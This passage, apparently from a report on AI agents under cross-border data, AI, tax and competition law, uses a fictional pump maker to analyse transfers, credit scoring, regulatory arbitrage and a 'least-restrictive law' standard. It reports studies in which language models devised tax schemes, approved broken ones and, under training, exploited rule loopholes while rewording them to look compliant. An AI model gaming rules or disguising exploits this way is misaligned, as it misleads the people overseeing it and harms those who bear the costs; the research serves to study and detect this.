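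An employee who opens the firm's database on a laptop while travelling abroad makes no transfer, because she is part of the same controller. An agent working for Tarnwick can make one, even though it has no legal personality of its own. It runs on a company's servers and acts through tool calls, which are instructions it sends to other software. If another company outside the EEA receives personal data through such a call, the call is a transfer.

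*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) recommends that providers start with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. Part of the inventory for Task B might look like this.

| Step in the workflow | Transfer under the GDPR? |
|---|---|
| The agent puts customer records in a prompt to the model | No, if an EU company runs the model in Ireland and nobody outside the EEA has access; yes, if the prompt goes to a US company's servers |
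| It checks a plumber's name with a web search tool | Yes, if the search company receiving the name is outside the EEA |
| It sends the records to the scoring software in Singapore | Yes |
| It gives the Singapore team a login to the Dutch database | Yes, even if the team downloads nothing |
| The Singapore company consults a credit bureau in India | An onward transfer, with conditions of its own |
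| The agent's activity log goes to a monitoring service in the US | Yes, if the log contains personal data |
| A contractor in India views a failed run to repair it | Yes |
| The scores return to Rotterdam | No, though Singapore's export rules may apply |

The search, the log and the repair are easy to miss because nobody asked the agent to send data abroad. Conventional software usually has a fixed list of recipients, which a lawyer can check once, but an agent that picks its own tools can add a recipient in the middle of a task. Tarnwick could limit the agent to approved tools and have it replace names with customer numbers before calling them. Customer numbers are still personal data if someone can link them to a person, but leaking them does less damage than leaking names.

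### What makes a transfer lawful

The easiest basis for a transfer is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission recognises that a country protects personal data well enough. Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom have one, but Singapore does not, so Tarnwick needs another basis.

Most firms use standard contractual clauses, which are contract terms written by the Commission. The Singapore company would promise to protect the records, restrict further sharing and report government demands for the records. A corporate group can instead ask regulators to approve its internal rules. The GDPR also has exceptions for particular situations, such as when a customer explicitly consents, but they suit occasional transfers better than routine scoring.

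The clauses are a contract between two companies and do not bind a government, so the CJEU held in *Schrems II* (2020) that the sender must also check whether the law in the receiving country would defeat the protection. If it would, the sender must add safeguards or stop the transfer. According to JD Supra's *EDPB publishes final recommendations*, a firm can consider the recipient's past experience of government requests, but must document its reasoning and support it with several sources. Encryption can protect data that a foreign company only stores, but it helps little in Task B because the Singapore company has to read the records to score them.

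Before each transfer, an agent can check whether Tarnwick has signed clauses that cover the recipient, the kind of data and the purpose, and stop if there are none. The judgement about Singapore's surveillance law is for Tarnwick's lawyers, who should make it before anyone switches the agent on.

### The TikTok fine

Tarnwick's arrangement resembles one that led to a €530 million fine for TikTok. Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced the fine in May 2025 after examining transfers of European users' data to China. The EDPB's *Irish Supervisory Authority fines TikTok €530 million and orders corrective measures* attributes €485 million of it to the transfers and €45 million to telling users too little about them. Much of the case concerned remote access to that data by staff in China, which lasted about a year and a half, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Irish Data Protection Commission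 fines TikTok €530 million*.

TikTok was at fault because it "failed to verify, guarantee and demonstrate" protection essentially equivalent to the EU's, as quoted in Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland fines TikTok €530 million for data transfers to China*. The regulator did not have to show that the Chinese government had taken anyone's data. TikTok had consistently denied storing European data in China, then told the regulator that servers there had held a limited amount, as Duball reports in *Ireland's DPC finalizes TikTok decision with potential data transfer ban*. A firm whose agents copy data between services could easily make the same mistake about where its data are stored.

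The decision gave TikTok six months to comply and ordered it to suspend the transfers. *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Ireland's High Court upheld the findings and the fine in June 2026 but told the regulator to reconsider the suspension. The court's objection was procedural, so it gives Tarnwick no reason to think the transfer rules have loosened.

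### When a foreign authority wants the data

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court or authority's order that a firm hand over personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. Without such an agreement, the firm may still be able to disclose the data, because Article 48 leaves the other grounds for transfer open. Under guidance that the EDPB finalised in 2025, the firm needs both a legal basis for disclosing the data and a ground for transferring them, and a foreign order by itself provides neither.

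The US CLOUD Act of 2018, by contrast, requires communications and cloud providers within US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. The authorities still need a warrant or another form of legal process. Congress passed the act while the Supreme Court was considering whether Microsoft had to hand over emails stored in Dublin. If Tarnwick's agent moved from Virginia to Ireland, US authorities could still demand its data if an American company controlled the servers.

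The US CLOUD Act lets a provider object to a demand for a customer's data if the customer is neither American nor resident in the US and disclosure would risk breaking the law of a country that has a suitable agreement with the US. The United Kingdom and Australia have agreements, and the EU has been negotiating one since 2019. Without an agreement, a provider can still ask the court to defer to the foreign law on grounds of comity, but the court may refuse.

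The EDPB discusses a Danish company whose processor is the EU subsidiary of a foreign parent. There is no transfer as long as the data stay in the EU and nobody outside has access, but there is one if the subsidiary complies with a foreign government's demand for the data. The Danish company should consider that risk before it hires the processor. Tarnwick is in the same position if it buys its agent from the Irish subsidiary of a US developer. The US government would serve its demand on the developer or the cloud company, and the agent may never learn of it, so telling the agent to refuse illegal transfers would not prevent this one.

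### The order to keep ChatGPT logs

OpenAI faced a related problem on 13 May 2025, when a US magistrate judge in New York ordered it to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those that a user or a privacy law required it to erase. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. *The New York Times* and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence.

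A district judge upheld the order in June. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or business customers with zero-data-retention contracts. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September, but it had to keep the logs it had already saved. The court separately ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and the district judge confirmed that order in January 2026.

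The GDPR limits how long a firm may keep personal data and gives people a right to have it erased. OpenAI fought the American order to keep chats but complied in the meantime. It is not clear that the order directly conflicted with the GDPR, because the right to erasure has an exception for data that a firm needs for legal claims, and its wording does not limit this to claims in Europe. OpenAI could have relied on that exception for chats that reproduced newspaper articles. It is much harder to see why the claims required keeping millions of other people's conversations about subjects such as illness or divorce. Another exception, for legal obligations, covers only duties under EU law or the law of an EU member state, so an American order doesn't qualify.

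Article 48 also fits the case poorly, because it covers orders to transfer or disclose data, and OpenAI initially had only to keep the data. Even if it applied, American courts would not treat a European prohibition as decisive. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that American judges could still demand evidence despite a French law against supplying it for foreign lawsuits, though they should consider comity.

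Suppose Tarnwick had promised customers that its suppliers would delete its plumbers' records within a month, and was sending those records to OpenAI through an ordinary business account that summer. The court's order would have made the promise false without any action by Tarnwick. A zero-retention contract would have prevented this, as would leaving the names out of the prompts.

### Storage in China and data about Americans

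China's Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law, both of 2021, forbid anyone to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without the Chinese government's approval. This applies regardless of the nationality of the people the data describe. If Tarnwick's Singapore company ran its scoring on a cloud service in Shanghai, these laws would cover the copies of Dutch plumbers' data stored there.

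The GDPR requires a controller to give its regulator access to the personal data the regulator needs for an investigation. If the Dutch regulator investigated the scores and the only full set of records was in Shanghai, Tarnwick might have to choose between breaking Dutch law and breaking Chinese law while it waited for approval. Tarnwick can easily avoid this if it arranges early to keep a complete copy in the Netherlands.

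The US Justice Department's bulk data rule, in force since April 2025, applies based on whom the data describe. It limits the access that Americans and American companies may give to "countries of concern", originally China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and to people and firms tied to them. For most kinds of data, it applies only above a twelve-month threshold of 100 people for human genomes, 10,000 for financial or health data and 100,000 for lists of ordinary identifiers. The rule still applies if the data are encrypted or anonymised.

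Task B involves no data about Americans, and Singapore isn't on the list. But suppose the US parent adds the payment histories of 12,000 American customers and tells its own agent to find the cheapest scoring service, which turns out to be in Shenzhen. The parent could use the service only if it met US government security requirements, and the rule would prohibit it from selling the data to the Chinese firm. A scoring service in Singapore could raise the same problem, since the rule also covers firms at least half owned by companies from a listed country. OFAC's 50 percent rule uses a similar ownership test.

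### What the AI Act adds to credit scoring

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their use. It covers deployers in the EU and, under *Article 2* (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), foreign providers and deployers if a system's output "is used" in the EU. A provider is whoever develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The Act covers the Singapore company, which has no office in Europe, because its scores decide who gets credit in Utrecht.

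Task B is close to the case that lawmakers had in mind. The preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 22* page, describes an EU firm that hires a foreign one to run a high-risk system on data from the EU and then receives the output. The stated aim is to stop firms from getting around the act in this way. However, the preamble refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while the act's own article doesn't require that intent. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024), an article in the journal *Data Protection Ireland*, calls this a material difference. If the Singapore company scored customers only for Asian sales and a manager in Rotterdam later used the results, the act's article would apply, but the preamble's description might not. This difference doesn't help Tarnwick, because the scores in Task B are meant for Rotterdam from the start.

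The act lists credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use. The rules for such uses were due to apply from August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For a private firm's system already in service by then, the rules apply only if its design later changes significantly. Tarnwick could therefore launch a scoring system next spring and run it for years without having to meet them. If the system is an agent, it may be hard to tell whether replacing its underlying model with a new version counts as a significant change.

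It is also unclear whether Tarnwick's customers count as individuals for this purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) counts sole traders as natural persons, even in their business dealings. But an example just below excludes the credit score of an unincorporated business's owner from the rule if the score uses only business data. On that reading, the rule would cover a plumber's credit score if it included her mortgage, but not if it was based only on her unpaid invoices. The draft also excludes a system that only sets prices, unless it assesses creditworthiness as part of the same process.

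Splitting the job among several agents would not help Tarnwick, because the Commission would assess linked components as one system. This would apply even if one agent gathered the records in Rotterdam, a second calculated the score in Singapore and a third recommended a credit limit.

From December 2027, the provider of a high-risk scoring system will have to manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer will have to assign trained staff to oversee the system, tell customers that it is being used and assess the effect on their rights before first use. If Tarnwick turns a general-purpose agent into a credit scorer, it may also take on the provider's duties. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the act's requirements.

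A general-purpose agent can also end up doing high-risk work without anyone deciding that it should. In *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue that the act assumes AI systems have clear boundaries and risks that stay fairly stable once they are in use. Tarnwick's agent might write invoices all week, and then on Friday afternoon a manager might ask it to rank customers by how likely they are to pay.

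During the delay, plumbers are still protected by the GDPR, which restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about a German credit agency, the CJEU held that producing a score counts as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Tarnwick may therefore need a specific legal ground, such as explicit consent, and a way for customers to reach a human and contest the result.

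### Do firms apply the strictest rule everywhere?

Differences between countries' laws would matter less to an agent if companies applied the EU's rules worldwide. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argued in 2012 that they often do, and named this the "Brussels effect". She reasoned that the EU market is too large to abandon, so companies meet its standards, and that they apply the same standards elsewhere when making separate versions of a product would cost more than making a single strict one. The argument depends on the product being hard to vary by region.

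There is good evidence for the effect in data protection. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) followed more than 110,000 websites before and after the GDPR took effect. The sites, including those the GDPR did not bind, substantially reduced their connections to outside technology firms. Microsoft extended the GDPR's main individual rights to its consumers worldwide in 2018.

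Facebook did the reverse that year, moving about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish company's terms to its American company's, which took them out of the GDPR's reach. In 2024 Apple opened iPhones to rival app stores in the EU but not elsewhere, and Meta withheld the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 model from European users. These firms split their products because they could do so cheaply, or because they thought European compliance would cost too much. That fits Bradford's theory, but it means the effect is unlikely where firms can comply by changing a setting for each country.

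Some parts of an AI agent are hard to vary by country, and others are easy. A developer is unlikely to train a separate model for each country, so rules on training can spread. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) notes that the copyright limits in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to training material from anywhere in the world. The paper overstates the code's force by calling it a condition of access to the EU market, since signing it is voluntary. The rest of an agent is easy to vary by region, including where it runs, how long it keeps logs, which tools it may call and when it must ask a human. The same model may therefore handle Dutch records carefully under one company's settings and send them anywhere under another's.

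Some of these laws also conflict, so a firm cannot satisfy them all by following the strictest one. For example, it cannot obey both a US order to keep a chat log and a European duty to delete it. A later section discusses whether an agent should follow the strictest law in other cases.

For Task B, Tarnwick could avoid much of the trouble by moving the software instead of the data. If the Singapore company sent its scoring program to Rotterdam and the Dutch subsidiary ran it there, the records could stay in the Netherlands, as long as nobody in Singapore could log in and the agent's other tools also kept the data in Europe. The plumbers would keep their rights under the GDPR and the AI Act, and Tarnwick would have one fewer country's law to check.

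## Relocation, regulatory arbitrage and evasion

In Task C, a manager tells Tarnwick's agent to book the group's patent income wherever taxes are lowest and rules are lightest. The agent could do that by moving the engineers who develop the patents, by just drafting a new contract, or by lying to a tax office. The law treats these methods very differently, and the instruction doesn't specify which one the manager wants.

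### Four responses to an unwelcome rule

Suppose the Dutch subsidiary owns patents that its engineers in Rotterdam developed. If Tarnwick moves real activity (people, equipment or decisions) to another country, the applicable law changes because the facts have changed. If a dozen engineers relocate to Singapore and run the patent business there, Singapore has a good claim to tax what they earn.

Jurisdiction shopping means choosing a place for an activity, company or dispute because of its law or courts. The term describes a motive, so it overlaps with the other three. Tarnwick might put a licensing company in Ireland because it prefers Irish company law, whether or not it sends anyone to work there.

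In regulatory arbitrage, a firm changes the form or legal location of an activity, but not its substance, to come under a lighter rule. Tarnwick's agent could assign the patents to the Singapore company by contract while the same engineers in Rotterdam kept doing all the work.

Evasion is breaking a rule that applies, usually with concealment. The agent would evade tax if it backdated that contract to cover last year's income. In Task A, it would evade the embargo if it sold pumps to a distributor in Panama, knowing the pumps were bound for Havana, and listed Panama as the final destination on the export papers.

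The law professor Victor Fleischer gave the standard account of arbitrage in *Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010). Its abstract, reprinted on TaxProf Blog, describes firms exploiting "a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment". *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman 2019) recounts Fleischer's example of a company that would be easiest to govern if it incorporated in Delaware, but incorporates in Bermuda to save tax, with the same underlying business either way. Fleischer considers such planning rational as long as the savings exceed the extra cost of the transaction.

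The gap can also exist within one country. Pollman cites Uber and other platform companies, which structure their businesses so that their workers do not count as employees. An agent told to find the lightest rules might therefore relabel Tarnwick's licence fees as payments for a service without ever looking abroad.

### What Task C would save

Suppose the patents earn €10 million a year, the Netherlands taxes this income at 25%, and the Singapore company pays an incentive rate of 5%. Booking the income in Singapore cuts the tax from €2.5 million to €0.5 million. (The real Dutch headline rate is 25.8%, with a lower rate for some patent income.)

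The global minimum tax, also known as Pillar Two, requires groups with revenue of at least €750 million to pay at least 15% tax in every country where they operate, according to PKF's *Pillar Two in 2026*. If Tarnwick is that large, it owes another €1 million, which halves that saving.

| Treatment of the €10 million | Total tax | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands at 25% | €2.5 million | none |
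| Singapore at 5%, no minimum tax | €0.5 million | €2.0 million |
| Singapore, topped up to 15% | €1.5 million | €1.0 million |
| Singapore, plus US tax on passive royalties at 21% | €2.1 million | €0.4 million |

The third row leaves out a deduction for real activity. In 2026 a group can exclude 9.4% of its local payroll and a share of the value of its local buildings and equipment from the income subject to the top-up. If Tarnwick paid staff in Singapore €3 million a year, the payroll exclusion would reduce the top-up by about €28,000, which is little reason to move staff there.

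Whether a group with an American parent pays the extra €1 million now depends on where it books the income. Under three rules, the top-up can be charged by the low-tax country, by the parent's country or, if neither does so, by other countries where the group operates. Mayer Brown (2026) explains that a January 2026 agreement excludes US-parented groups from the second and third rules, on the grounds that US law already taxes their foreign profits robustly. Countries can still charge domestic top-up taxes, as Debevoise's *OECD Releases Pillar Two Guidance Introducing Side-by-Side Exemption for U.S. Multinationals* (2026) notes, and will reassess the arrangement by 2029.

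Singapore has had a domestic top-up tax since 2025, so Tarnwick would still owe the €1 million there. In a country without one, the minimum tax would no longer apply to the income. BDO's *OECD Releases Guidance on Side-by-Side System* says the exemption covers only accounting periods beginning on or after 1 January 2026, so Tarnwick's obligations for 2024 and 2025 remain. The campaigners Milin and Georges, in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, call the result fragmented and flawed, though they prefer it to abandoning the tax.

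An agent that accounted only for the minimum tax would still miscalculate the saving. US law taxes an American parent on some passive income of its foreign subsidiaries, including royalties that don't come from a subsidiary's own active business. A Singapore company that merely held the patents would probably not count as having such a business. The parent would then owe 21%, with a credit for the tax paid in Singapore, and the saving would shrink to about €0.4 million.

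Even this assumes that the Netherlands accepts the move. Companies in the same group must charge each other market prices, and under OECD guidelines most of the profit from a patent belongs with the companies that develop, maintain and manage it. If the Dutch subsidiary still did all of that work in Rotterdam, the Dutch tax office could attribute most of the €10 million to the subsidiary and tax it. It could also tax the gain if the subsidiary sold the patents to Singapore.

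### Where courts draw the line

European courts tolerate a good deal of jurisdiction shopping. In *Centros* (1999), a Danish couple registered a company in England, which had no minimum capital for private companies. The company had never traded in England when they applied to open a branch in Denmark, where a new company needed 200,000 kroner. Denmark refused to register the branch because the couple were plainly avoiding its capital rule. The CJEU held that Denmark had to register it, since choosing the member state with the least restrictive company law is not in itself an abuse. Denmark could still act against fraud. The court also noted that creditors could see they were dealing with an English company.

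Tax law requires more substance. In *Cadbury Schweppes* (2006), the British confectionery group had finance subsidiaries in Dublin taxed at 10%. Britain sought £8.6 million from the parent under rules that taxed parent companies on the profits of such subsidiaries. The CJEU held that Britain could apply those rules only to "wholly artificial arrangements" meant to escape British tax. A group could choose Ireland for its lower rate if the subsidiary really operated there, which a court could check from its premises, staff and equipment.

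Under *Cadbury Schweppes*, the dozen engineers in Singapore would probably protect Tarnwick even if the manager had written "this is purely for tax" in the instruction, but the contract that moves only the patents has no such protection. But Singapore is outside the EU, so Tarnwick could not simply rely on the freedom of establishment that decided both cases.

General anti-avoidance rules let tax authorities disregard arrangements that comply with the wording of a tax law but defeat its purpose. EU member states have had to apply one to company tax since 2019. It covers arrangements that have a main purpose of gaining a tax advantage that defeats the law's aim and are "not genuine", meaning that they lack valid commercial reasons reflecting economic reality. A US statute sets a similar test. Where it applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position and have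 a substantial purpose apart from federal income tax.

These rules show a weakness in telling an agent to refuse only what is illegal. An anti-avoidance rule lets the authority tax Tarnwick as if the contract did not exist, but it doesn't usually make signing the contract an offence. The agent could therefore draft the assignment legally and then prepare a false tax return by reporting that Singapore ran the patent business. It has to judge the whole plan, including how Tarnwick will describe it to the authorities.

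### A takeover below every threshold

Arbitrage can also give a company power over its competitors. Suppose Veldhoek, a fictional rival of Tarnwick, has sales of €40 million a year in the Netherlands, including €8 million from licensing a patented pressure controller that most other pump makers need. Under Dutch law, firms must notify the competition authority of a merger if their combined worldwide turnover exceeds €150 million and at least two of them each have a turnover of €30 million or more in the Netherlands. Tarnwick would have to do this if it bought Veldhoek, and the authority could block the deal.

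Tarnwick's agent proposes buying only the controller patents and hiring the engineers who work on them. The acquired business has Dutch turnover of €8 million, well below the threshold. The agent checks the other countries where Veldhoek sells and adjusts the package until it falls below every threshold, including those based on the price of the deal. Tarnwick gains control of the part its competitors depend on, and no authority has to approve the purchase in advance.

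Microsoft's 2024 deal with the AI company Inflection was somewhat similar in form. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and paid to license its models, without buying the company. The UK competition authority decided it could review the arrangement as a merger, and then cleared it.

Firms that avoid notifying a merger are still subject to competition law. The CJEU held in *Towercast* (2023) that a national authority can later examine a merger below the notification thresholds as a possible abuse of dominance. American authorities can challenge a harmful merger of any size, and US notification rules disregard arrangements made to avoid filing. However, in *Illumina* (2024), the CJEU stopped the European Commission from reviewing deals at the request of countries that lacked the power to review those deals. Italy, Denmark and some other member states let their authorities call in certain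 smaller deals for review.

### Questions an agent can ask

An agent can check whether a relocation plan moves any real activity by using the company's own records to compare staff, premises and decision-making before and after. If only the name on a contract changes, the plan is arbitrage at best, and the agent should expect an anti-avoidance rule to apply.

To find out whether the plan depends on concealment, the agent can ask whether it would still work if Tarnwick described it fully and accurately to the authorities. The *Centros* plan worked even though Denmark knew all about it. A backdated contract works only if nobody finds out, so the agent should refuse to write one. EU law also requires advisers, or in some cases the company itself, to report certain cross-border tax arrangements within thirty days, including transfers of hard-to-value patents between related companies. Having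 to report an arrangement doesn't make it illegal, but failing to report it breaks the law.

The agent should also work out who bears the harm and whether they can hold anyone to account. Riles (2016), in *Managing Regulatory Arbitrage*, gives the example of the insurer AIG, whose traders at a London subsidiary were largely beyond the reach of US regulators. In 2008 they nearly ruined the American parent and left American taxpayers exposed to a $182 billion rescue. The US government recovered the money with a profit, but taxpayers had carried the risk without a say in how the London office was run. In the Veldhoek deal, farmers who buy other makers' pumps could pay more and would probably never learn why.

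Finally, the rule that the plan is meant to avoid may still apply because of the plan's effects. Competition law applied this way in *Towercast*, and many other public laws follow the same principle. Private law can work similarly. A Jotwell review of Riles's work describes a fraud claim involving an American investor, a French employee, a London branch and a contract under English law. No single factor, such as location or the chosen law, settles which law applies, so a firm that has arranged only one of them cannot be sure of the result.

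These questions overlap with those in Anthropic's constitution about process, accountability and transparency, but most of the answers here come from documents rather than a developer's view of fairness. The questions don't always settle whether a plan is legal. The Veldhoek deal could be lawful and still do badly on harm and effects. If so, the agent should tell the manager and send the plan to a competition lawyer before anyone signs.

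### How well AI systems find loopholes

Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, built a system for a problem much like Task C. They translated selected company and tax rules from several countries into code and let a search program create subsidiaries, transfer a patent and license it between them. Every plan they compared earned revenue in the same four countries, so profits after tax should have been about equal in a neutral tax system, but they varied widely. The most profitable plans relied on two Dutch provisions behind the "Dutch sandwich", a well-known scheme for sending profits through the Netherlands to a tax haven. The researchers had chosen the rules with that scheme in mind, so the program rediscovered a known loophole.

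Language models can devise tax schemes from the legal text itself. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested two models from 2024 on 36 cases based on known American tax schemes. In each case, the models received the relevant law, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, and had to devise a scheme. A tax expert judged that OpenAI's o1-preview produced a workable plan in 11 of the 36 cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 7.

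One of o1-preview's plans appeared to be new. A taxpayer and some partners invest through a common trust fund, which holds two offsetting financial bets. The fund first sells the losing bet, and most of the loss goes to the taxpayer. The partners then put in more money, so that most of the gain goes to them when the fund sells the winning bet later that year. In a follow-up article, however, the same researchers called the plan "probably a loser in court" and said the taxpayer would probably have to report it to the authorities, according to TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026).

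The models were too willing to accept schemes that did not work. The researchers changed one step in each scheme so that the scheme would certainly fail, then asked three newer models whether it was at least "viable", meaning that it had some reasonable legal basis. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12 of the 36 broken schemes, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 14 and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 20. The models rejected all 36 when asked whether they were "correct", but the researchers had reworded the broken steps until this happened. Many real tax schemes are viable enough to avoid penalties but would lose in court, and taxpayers who use them hope not to be audited. An agent like Tarnwick's will approve many of these schemes if it checks only for a reasonable argument.

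Those models are now old. Training can also push a model towards loopholes without anyone asking for them. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 32 real sets of rules as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes. They trained a fairly small open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to write plans that scored well under each set, for example by getting a traveller to a destination as cheaply as possible. After each successful exploit, they added a rule against it and continued. The prompts never mentioned loopholes, yet the loopholes in the model's plans matched 61.25% of the historical fixes.

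The model already had part of that ability. Without further training, it reached 53.75% when the researchers sampled many plans, and it may have read about some of these loopholes, since all of them were public. The training still made a difference. Over a hundred rounds, later plans often kept the same exploit and reworded it to look compliant with the new rules. The experiment ran in a simulation scored by another language model, so it does not show that the plans would have worked on real regulators.

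The usual safeguards had little effect. Models often refused when Liu and colleagues asked directly for loopholes, but almost never when asked to maximise a score. When told to look for its own exploits, the trained model flagged only 37% of them on average. The manager's instruction in Task C resembles the request to maximise a score, because "wherever taxes are lowest" doesn't sound harmful. Courts may face similar exploits. In *LegalSim* (2025), simulated litigants found procedural moves that were legal but mainly imposed costs and delay on the other side.

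### The right to plan, and the effect of cheap planning

The American judge Learned Hand gave the classic defence of tax planning in 1934, when he wrote that anyone may arrange their affairs to keep their taxes as low as possible and that "there is not even a patriotic duty to increase one's taxes." This is a serious argument for a legality standard, because taxpayers need to know in advance what they owe and legislatures often want firms to respond to a lower rate. Singapore, for example, offers its incentive to attract companies like Tarnwick. An agent that turned down every tax saving would also leave its deployer paying more tax than its competitors.

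But Hand ruled against the taxpayer, Evelyn Gregory, who had created a company, used it to pass shares to herself at a lower tax rate, and dissolved it, all within a few days. Each step followed the wording of the statute on corporate reorganisations. Hand held that the transaction was not what Congress had meant by a reorganisation, and the Supreme Court agreed the next year. Gregory was free to choose a transaction with a lower tax, but she had to actually carry it out. The paper version of Task C has much the same defect.

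Hand was also writing at a time when such planning took a good lawyer. Fleischer asked what keeps arbitrage in check, and *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) lists law, transaction costs, professional standards, ethics and politics. Agents weaken several of these checks. Blair-Stanek and colleagues needed at least nine hours of expert time to construct and check each scheme, and many American tax lawyers charge over $1,000 an hour. A plumber wouldn't pay $9,000 for advice on a scheme that saves €2,000, but may well pay a few euros for computing. Professional standards are also a weaker check on agents because, unlike a lawyer, an agent has no licence that it can lose for signing off on a bad scheme.

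Pollman adds that countries' laws come in bundles. A company that moves for the tax rate must also accept the local courts and workforce, which discourages many moves. An agent could weaken this limit too, by splitting one business into parts and placing each under a different country's law.

Cheap tax planning is fairer in one respect, since rich and well-advised people have always had access to it. Fratrič and colleagues ask whether AI could make it broadly available. But governments can tolerate some loopholes only because few people use them. If many more people did, the state would have to raise other taxes or write blunter rules, and both could hurt people who had done no planning.

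Tax authorities can use the same tools. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave all 36 schemes to researchers at the US tax agency and published only five. *Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms*, by Bhattacharya at MIT, set an AI tax planner against an AI auditor so that each would adapt to the other. But closing a loophole often takes longer than finding one. Ireland announced in 2014 that it would close the "Double Irish", the scheme that companies combined with the Dutch sandwich, but let existing users keep it until 2020. In those six years, agents could have copied the scheme for every firm large enough to own a patent.

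## Does a least-restrictive standard forbid anything?

Under a least-restrictive standard, an agent goes ahead with a task if the most permissive country in some set allows it. How much the standard forbids depends on which countries are in the set.

Suppose Tarnwick and its rival Veldhoek make most of the pumps that Dutch farmers buy, and a manager tells Tarnwick's agent to agree on a minimum price with Veldhoek's agent. Dutch and EU competition law forbid this, as do the laws of most other countries, but some small countries still have no competition law.

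### Three readings

On the world reading, an act is legal if any country in the world allows it. The agent would then be allowed to fix prices, because a few countries have no rule against it.

Under the named-country reading, the deployer picks one country, perhaps in the agent's standing instructions, and the agent checks only that country's law. The agent refuses to fix prices if Tarnwick named the Netherlands, but agrees if Tarnwick named a country without a competition law.

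On the applicable-law reading, the agent follows the most lenient of the laws that already govern the task. Dutch and EU law govern sales to Dutch farmers. Neither allows the agreement, so the agent refuses.

| Task | World reading | Named-country reading | Applicable-law reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix pump prices with Veldhoek | Passes | Depends on the country | Fails |
| Sell pumps to Cuba (Task A) | Passes | Passes under Dutch law, fails under US law | Passes |
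| Invoice a customer for pumps that don't exist | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Taken literally, the world reading forbids almost nothing. Most criminal law covers little outside a country's borders, so a Dutch clerk who steals from a warehouse in Rotterdam breaks no Mongolian law. Under a more sensible version, the test is whether the act would be legal if it had happened entirely in the other country. Theft is a crime in Mongolia, so the agent would refuse to help the clerk.

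### The collapse argument

Even on the sensible version, there is an argument that the standard collapses:

1. An act passes if one available country permits it.
2. The deployer can make a country available at low cost.
3. For most acts worth forbidding, some country permits them or has no rule against them.

So the standard forbids little that the deployer wants to do. It might still forbid helping with a murder, but an agent at a pump company could work for years without getting such a request.

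Let P₁ be the set of acts that country 1 permits, P₂ the set that country 2 permits, and so on up to Pₙ.

- Legal somewhere: P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ (the union, every act that at least one country permits)
- Legal everywhere: P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ (the intersection, only the acts that all of them permit)

Adding a country can enlarge the union (the actions that at least one country permits) but never shrink it. The reverse is true of the intersection (the actions that every country permits). When a firm expands into ten more countries, it takes on more legal duties, yet an agent that checks only the union may approve more actions than before.

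Suppose each country bans some harmful act with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that all n countries ban it is 0.9ⁿ, which falls quickly as n grows.

| Countries | All of them ban it | At least one permits it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 193 | about 1 in 680 million | almost certain |

This can happen even if every government means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when any one of several people can take a step that affects them all, and each acts on an honest judgement of the common good, someone will take the step more often than is best. Legislatures are in a similar position under the world reading, because the agent needs only one of them to allow an act. If each of twenty legislatures recognises a harmful act as harmful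 nine times out of ten, there is an 88% chance that at least one will wrongly allow it.

### Why real laws are not independent

Countries copy each other's statutes, inherit them from former colonial rulers and sign the same treaties. A single EU regulation covers 27 countries. If every country banned the same 90% of harmful acts, the standard would forbid that 90% however many countries were in the set.

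Countries agree more about some kinds of acts than others. Suppose half of all harmful acts are core crimes such as theft, which each country bans with probability 99.9%, and the other half are breaches of regulation, which each country bans with probability 80.1%. The average is still 90%. If fifty countries' bans are independent within each group, the chance that all fifty ban a given core crime is 95%, while the chance that they all ban a given regulatory breach is about 1 in 66,000.

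A government may also write a lenient rule to attract business that strict rules elsewhere drive away, as tax havens do. A deployer looking for a permissive country may therefore find one more easily than the arithmetic suggests, at least for business that can move.

### Is there always a permissive country?

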